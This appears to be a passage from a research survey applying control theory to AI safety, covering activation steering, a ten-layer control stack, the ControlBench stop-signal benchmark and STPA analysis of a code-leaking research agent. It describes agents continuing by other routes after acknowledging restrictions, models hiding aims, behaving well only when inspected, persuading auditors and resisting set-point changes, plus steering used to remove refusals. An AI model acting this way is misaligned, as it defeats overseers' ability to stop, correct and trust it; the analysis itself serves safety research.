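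Skifstad and colleagues prove a bound on how far the reading can differ from its set-point, and the bound held in their test on Gemma-2-2B. It doesn't limit how far the reading can differ from what people mean by toxicity.

Other papers extend the approach. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) uses a gate to select which tokens to steer, while keeping the total amount of steering fixed. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (2026) applies similar ideas to models for robots.

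### Controlling outputs and controlling aims

Keeping a toxicity score low is a much smaller task than controlling what an AI system is trying to achieve. Two investment assistants could both write politely while one recommends whatever suits the client and the other recommends whatever pays the highest commission. A toxicity controller would have nothing to correct in either. Someone could probably find a prompt that makes each of them write "diversify" as its next word, but they would still choose different trades over the following year. Controlling a single output is not enough to control a system's aim, which shows in what the system does across many situations, including some that nobody has tested.

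A controller for a model's aims would need a way to measure them. For toxicity, developers can collect toxic and harmless texts and calculate the direction between them. For aims, they would need correctly labelled examples of the model pursuing good and bad aims. If a model conceals a bad aim, developers will label its behaviour as good. The truthfulness experiments go beyond tone, but they test whether a model repeats popular myths, not whether it deceives someone for gain.

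Kong's value function comes closer, because it predicts how a whole reply will turn out. But its horizon ends with the reply, and every reply from the commission-seeking assistant might score well with the reward model while the client keeps losing money. A value function for the year's results would need a reward that reflects those results and a state that includes the client's account.

An AI agent affects the world only through its outputs, so an overseer who can correct every token could make the agent's aims matter less, but only if the overseer can tell where an output will lead. Predicting this is also difficult for a safety filter.

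These methods also treat the model as passive, but a model that could set its own activations might make the controller's readings look normal. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well 25 models could change their activations when told to, for example by engaging a concept and adjusting its intensity. Scores ranged from 0.059 to 0.538 and didn't rise with model size. Newer models mostly scored lower than older ones in the same family, and almost none could direct the change to a chosen layer. These results are mildly reassuring, but the models were following instructions and had no reason to evade a monitor.

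### Who gets to steer?

Soatto and colleagues concluded from their own result that a controllable model responds to suitable inputs from an attacker as well as from an overseer. They suggest designing the way a chatbot picks its words so that the chatbot turns back before it reaches an undesirable state, and placing safeguards on both inputs and outputs. To search for prompts of four tokens or more, Bhargava and colleagues used an algorithm that other researchers had developed to get past models' safety training.

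An overseer therefore wants a model that responds strongly to the overseer's inputs and weakly to everyone else's. In control terms, a hostile prompt is a disturbance, and live feedback can counteract some disturbances. If the prompt moves the toxicity reading away from its set-point, A-LQR applies a correction proportional to the deviation. It does not correct for a prompt that elicits dangerous instructions in polite language, because the toxicity reading stays at its set-point.

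Activation steering gives the overseer an advantage as long as the developer keeps the model's weights private, because customers can send prompts but can't edit the activations directly. Once the weights are public, anyone can run the same controller with a different set-point. Nguyen's and Skifstad's teams showed that their methods can also suppress a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

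## Which research programmes follow, and can they be carried out?

Edwin Chong, then president of the IEEE Control Systems Society, wrote a column called "The Control Problem" in the April 2017 issue of IEEE Control Systems Magazine. He told control engineers that the problem of keeping control of machines more intelligent and powerful than people belonged to their field. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he called it the problem of "controlling controllers" and said it was not very different in principle from problems in control textbooks. He left open whether anyone could solve it, but thought it at least plausible that control engineers could make important contributions.

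Textbooks do cover controllers that steer other controllers. In *cascade control*, an outer controller chooses the set-point of an inner one, as a householder does by turning a thermostat from 22 to 19 degrees. Engineers usually make the inner loop much faster than the outer one, so that it reaches one set-point before the next arrives. An AI that works faster than its overseers fits this pattern if it accepts each new set-point. If it scores a change of set-point as a loss, like the heating system that scores better by disconnecting its panel, its speed makes it harder for the overseers to control.

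Chong called for work but did not offer a method. Two later proposals, Millidge's feedback loop around self-improvement and Bajcsy and Fisac's predictive guardrails, are in the spirit of that call. Three other programmes apply control ideas mainly to the model in training, to an agent while it runs, and to the company that runs the agent.

### A stack of controls

Perrier thinks many results in alignment research concern particular models and are hard to generalise or compare, and he proposes to address this with formal control theory. He also thinks nobody has a clear account of how methods at different levels of an AI system affect each other, and for this he proposes an *Alignment Control Stack* of ten layers.

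| Layer | An example of control at that layer |
|---|---|
| 1. Physical infrastructure | Adjusting the voltage and clock speed of chips |
| 2. System software | Limiting which files and connections an AI process can use |
| 3. AI framework | Cutting back training updates that grow too large |
| 4. Model architecture | Removing connections that contribute little |
| 5. Training process | Choosing the data, the objective and the learning rate |
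| 6. Behavioural output | Filtering answers, or passing doubtful ones to a person |
| 7. Interpretability | Altering an internal part known to cause a behaviour |
| 8. Safety and alignment | Building reward models and searching for harmful behaviour |
| 9. Multiple agents | Setting rules for communication and incentives |
| 10. Society | Regulating AI and assessing its effects |

Layers interact vertically when one depends on another. Bad training data at layer 5 can defeat a good filter at layer 6, and harm noticed at layer 10 may require new training data at layer 5. Perrier wants each layer to provide a guarantee to the layer above, such as a bound on how often something happens, so that engineers can combine the guarantees.

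Suppose training ensures that at most 1% of a model's answers are toxic, and a filter catches 90% of toxic answers in tests. Together they reduce the rate to 0.1% only if the filter does equally well on the toxic answers that remain after training. If it misses most of those, the rate could be close to 1%. Engineers therefore need to know how the errors of the two layers are related, and neither guarantee provides that information.

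Horizontal interactions occur within a layer or between separate AI systems. Perrier would use game theory to analyse those between systems. For example, two trading agents might each earn 3 if both hold back and 1 if both rush. If only one rushes, it earns 4 and the other earns nothing. Each does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so they end up with 1 each. A regulator who fines rushing by more than 1 makes holding back the better choice. Perrier hopes to find such fixes for real systems but acknowledges that the equations for games that unfold over time may be very hard to solve.

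### A regulator for training

Perrier's toy model combines layers 5 and 6. Training subtracts an update $u$ from the parameters $\theta$, and developers see only the noisy score $y = c^\top\theta + v$.

At layer 5, a linear-quadratic regulator picks the updates that minimise the long-run total of

$$(\theta-\theta^*)^\top Q\,(\theta-\theta^*) + u^\top R\,u,$$

where $\theta^*$ holds the desired parameters, and $Q$ and $R$ weigh the distance from them against the size of the update. With one parameter and both weights equal to 1, the best update is $0.618\,(\theta-\theta^*)$. A parameter that starts at 10 with a target of 5 moves to 6.9, 5.7 and 5.3.

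At layer 6, a Kalman filter with gain $L$ uses the score to keep an estimate $\hat\theta$ of the parameters:

$$\hat\theta' = \hat\theta - u + L\,(y - c^\top\hat\theta).$$

The regulator then acts on $\hat\theta$ instead of $\theta$. A second controller can make small edits to the model's outputs, with a penalty that grows with the size of the edit. Under these assumptions, the separation principle lets engineers design the regulator and the filter separately and still achieve the lowest possible expected loss.

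Perrier's printed formulas contain two slips. His update rule omits $\theta^*$, so it would shrink every parameter towards zero, and his filter moves its estimate in the opposite direction from the update. Both are easy to fix, but other problems are more serious.

Perrier uses a constant filter gain $L$, which exists only if the uncertainty about $\theta$ levels off. With more than one parameter and noise in every direction, it does not level off, and the equation for a constant gain has no solution. For example, if there are two parameters and the score measures their sum, the score gives no information about their difference. If independent noise with a variance of 0.01 is added to each parameter at every update, the variance of the difference grows by 0.02 each time, and after 10,000 updates its standard deviation is about 14.

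**The model treats the wrong quantities as uncertain.** Developers don't need to estimate the parameters, because they have them on file. They don't know $\theta^*$, which the model takes as given. If they did, they could copy it into the network and stop training. They also have no fixed vector $c$, because the effect of changing one parameter depends on the values of the others.

**With a more realistic $c$, the regulator resembles ordinary training.** For small updates, developers can use the gradient of the score as a local $c$. If they look one step ahead and minimise the squared gap to a target score $y^*$ plus $r$ times the squared size of the update, the best update is

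$$u = \frac{y-y^*}{r+\lVert c\rVert^2}\;c.$$

This is a gradient step, which training already uses. Control theory would have to add something, such as planning over many updates or a bound on how far behaviour can drift.

Even a repaired version would combine a linear-quadratic regulator with a Kalman filter, and Doyle showed that this design has no guaranteed margin for error. Perrier presents the original version as an illustration, and it does show how to write two layers as one problem.

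Progress would mean finding a small set of variables, calculated from a real network, that predict how an update will change the network's behaviour on tests not used to choose the variables. A controller built on these variables should then keep some property steadier during retraining than ordinary methods do.

### Can people override an agent while it runs?

In *Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability*, Li, Feng and Sun (2026) focus on what happens after training. They call an AI system *controllable* if people can reliably stop, overrule, redirect or restrict it with explicit signals while it runs, and if it stays as useful as usual when nobody sends such a signal.

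This requirement is weaker than controllability in control engineering in one respect, since people need to bring the system to only a few states, such as "stopped", rather than to any state they choose. It is also stronger in that the system must obey the right people, whereas control theory covers only whether an input can move the plant, not whether the sender was entitled to move it.

Li and colleagues distinguish controllability from alignment, which shapes what a system does by default. A taxi driver with excellent judgement might still ignore a passenger who says "stop", while one with poor judgement might brake at once. The distinction matters most when people disagree with the system's judgement or have reason to doubt it.

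To measure controllability, Li and colleagues built ControlBench, a set of 900 tasks for AI agents. Each task combines an objective with a restriction or stop condition, and the agent fails if it continues towards the forbidden result. The tasks cover six kinds of harm, including running unauthorised commands and tampering with software that others rely on. The researchers generated candidate tasks with techniques for getting past safety training, filtered them with a language model, and had people make the final selection. They then tested the agent OpenClaw, running on GPT-5.2, with and without two sets of added safeguards.

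| | No added safeguards | SafeSkills | AutoSkills |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 63% failed | 58% | 59% |
| Gathering information about internal systems | 93% | 90% | 91% |
| Keeping unauthorised access to a system | 75% | 71% | 72% |

The safeguards made little difference. Each category has 150 tasks, so the drop from 93% to 90% is about five tasks and could easily be due to chance. Li and colleagues also report that agents often acknowledged a restriction, added cautious language and then carried on by another route. A test based only on the wording of the final answer could miss this.

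The results are weaker evidence about controllability than about safeguards. The comparison varies the safeguards but not the stop signal, so it can't isolate the signal's effect. Since the tasks come from techniques for eliciting harmful behaviour, many failures may be ordinary failures to refuse. The failure rate also doesn't measure the second half of the definition, so an agent that refused every task would get a perfect score.

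Li and colleagues propose to put control outside the model. Instead of using its tools directly, an agent would send each action through a layer that tracks who has authority, translates policies into enforceable limits, monitors the whole task, and can block, redirect or end it. The layer would also store earlier restrictions and keep a log. A bank does something similar when it blocks a card instead of asking the holder to stop spending. Li and colleagues describe the layer as a design target and have not built it.

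Li and colleagues also answer three objections. To those who expect better alignment to solve the problem, they reply that an override is for cases where alignment falls short. This is right, though better training might still fix many of the failures they measured. To those who say existing guardrails are enough, they reply that guardrails usually check one message or action at a time, so an agent can look for another route after each refusal. Their experiment supports this for two sets of safeguards. They also argue that making agents less useful is acceptable where mistakes could be irreversible. They acknowledge that someone has to decide who may interrupt a system, but they don't say who should make that decision.

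A convincing test would run the same tasks with and without a stop signal. Failures should fall almost to zero with the signal, and performance on harmless tasks should stay about the same without it. If the outer layer does the stopping, these results should hold however the agent words its plans and whichever route it tries.

### Accidents as failures of control

An override is useless if nobody uses it in time. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed a theory in which accidents result from inadequate control, in organisations as well as machines. Older hazard analysis methods mostly focus on parts that might break. Her method, *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), also covers accidents in which every part works as designed but an order comes late or someone misunderstands the situation.

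A controller in STPA can be an algorithm, a person or an organisation. The process it controls can be another controller (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024, *From Silos to Systems*), which is the case Chong had in mind. The analysis has four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. Then they map who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. Next, they ask how each control action could be unsafe. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe action.

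Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied this to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might leak secret code. The loss is stolen intellectual property, and one hazard is that the agent sends sensitive data outside the company. One of the control actions is for the Blue Team, the developers who maintain the monitoring, to shut the deployment down. It can be unsafe in four ways:

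| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes the action | The agent leaks data and the team doesn't shut it down |
| Someone takes it when they shouldn't | The team shuts the agent down although nothing has leaked |
| The timing is wrong | The team detects an attempted leak but delays the shutdown |
| It lasts for the wrong time | The shutdown continues long after the investigation is over |

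Mylius examines the delayed shutdown. In his scenario, the team detects the attempt, but the company is under competitive pressure to finish an important piece of research. He identifies four causes:

- The goal of fast research conflicts with the security rules.
- The team wrongly believes that it can let the agent finish safely under closer monitoring.
- Security staff lack the authority to insist on a shutdown when research leaders resist.
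- Decision-makers underestimate the damage from a leak compared with the cost of a delay.

The agent keeps running, the leak succeeds, and the company learns that business priorities can override its security rules. No component has failed, so testing the monitor or the off switch would not have revealed the problem.

Suppose, for example, that the agent needs 40 minutes to copy the code, an alert takes 30 minutes to reach the team, and approval from research leaders takes another hour. The shutdown would come 50 minutes too late. To prevent the copying through faster approval alone, the company would have to cut approval time to less than 10 minutes. It could instead let security staff act without approval, or have the system pause automatically until someone has looked at the alert. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), wrong timing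 and wrong duration may be especially hard to prevent because people and AI systems can act at such different speeds.

Mylius found causes that a published sketch of a safety argument for the same scenario did not make explicit. This is modest evidence for his method, because the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive and he accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. He also cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects behind at least four major incidents. They found these defects after the incidents had happened, which is easier than predicting incidents.

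Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, extended this work to a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. Their STPA also identified the risk that an order to stop an agent arrives too late. With a related method, they checked whether the published safety rules assign every task to someone. The rules named someone who could expand a deployment but nobody who could cut it back. Carlucci and colleagues note that companies may have assigned this task without saying so publicly.

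A third method is to look for safeguards that weaken through ordinary use. For example, reviewers may face more code each month, while staff add exceptions to permissions and remove alerts that rarely find anything. The same pressure to work faster causes all these changes. If four independent safeguards each miss 10% of problems, one problem in 10,000 gets past them all. If each comes to miss 20%, 16 in 10,000 do. A new model can weaken safeguards suddenly, because engineers tuned the monitoring to the old one.

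Carlucci and colleagues haven't confirmed that any of this happens in practice. They worked from descriptions of how companies are supposed to operate, used language models to suggest many of the candidate problems, and expect other analysts to draw up different lists. Mylius recommends a pilot inside an AI company that records the cost and compares the findings with those of existing methods. The best evidence would be real incidents whose causes the analysts had written down beforehand and the company's usual reviews had missed. Regular drills could also show whether the time from alert to shutdown stays shorter than the time an agent needs to do damage.

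### How feasible are these programmes?

Work on STPA can start now, because it requires a diagram and access to a company's staff rather than equations. The runtime layer that Li and colleagues propose requires a complete list of the ways an agent can act, which is practical for an agent with ten tools but much harder for one that writes and runs its own code. Perrier's programme is the hardest to carry out, because it requires a state, a model of how that state changes, and a target.

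Engineers agree on which variables describe the state of a chemical tank, such as temperature, pressure and level. For an AI agent, a complete state would include its parameters, its conversation, its stored notes and whatever other agents have told it. This is too much detail to be useful for control, just as the position of every air molecule would be for heating a room. Temperature is useful for heating because one number summarises what matters about all those molecules, but nobody has found a comparable summary of an AI system's aims.

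The size of the full state rules out the standard calculation. A linear-quadratic regulator uses a matrix with a row and a column for every state variable. For a network with a billion parameters, this matrix has $10^{18}$ entries, which take up two million terabytes at two bytes each. The dynamics are also unknown, and developers may have to measure them again for every new model.

Perrier replies to such objections that control theory has methods for uncertain and complicated systems. Robust control allows for errors in the model, controllers for swarms of robots handle behaviour that emerges from many parts, and model predictive control uses approximate plans over a short horizon. But each of these methods starts from some description of the system. Robust control needs a range of possible models that includes the real system, and model predictive control needs a model that is accurate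 for at least a few steps. Recht's criticism that engineers who approximate no longer know which problem they are solving also applies here. Perrier's answer shows that a system needn't be simple or fully known, but it doesn't show that anyone knows enough about large networks to apply these methods.

Some critics think researchers should study the inside of networks instead of applying control theory. Perrier answers that the two approaches complement each other. This is his most convincing reply, but it makes his programme depend on theirs, because interpretability research has to find good state variables for control theory to use.

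His reply on Goodhart's law is less persuasive. He says that every method based on optimization has this problem, and that robust and game-theoretic methods can allow for attempts to exploit the objective. The first point is true but doesn't solve the problem. As for the second, those methods work if designers can list the possible objectives and guard against the worst one. But if the list omits something people care about, as in the clinic that counted only new patients, a controller that is robust to every objective on the list can still sacrifice what was left out.

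Other critics prefer trial and error to formal analysis. Perrier does not object to experiments, but wants a framework for deciding when and how to adapt, and thinks formal methods can at least guide experiments and bound uncertainty. This aim is modest and reasonable, and Skifstad and colleagues' steering method is a small example of it. They used a regulator to choose corrections, then tested the result on real models.

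A plant that can model its controller may adapt to the controller's plans, which ordinary disturbances don't do. A capable AI, for example, might behave well only when it expects a test. Perrier suggests using game theory, and a simple inspection game illustrates its limits. Suppose a model gains 1 by misbehaving unobserved and loses 9 if an inspector catches it. Misbehaving leaves it worse off on average if inspectors check more than a tenth of its work at random. But if the model can recognise inspections, it can behave well during each one and misbehave the rest of the time, so only checking all of its work would deter it.

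The other two programmes are exposed to this too. Carlucci and colleagues' method for finding gradual decay assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the safeguards. Mylius does consider an agent that persuades a human auditor to approve a malicious program. He traces this to the agent having a channel to the auditor, the lack of a second check, and the same auditor dealing with the agent for long enough to form a relationship. A company can change all of these without knowing anything about the agent's parameters, though a sufficiently persuasive agent might win over a second auditor too.
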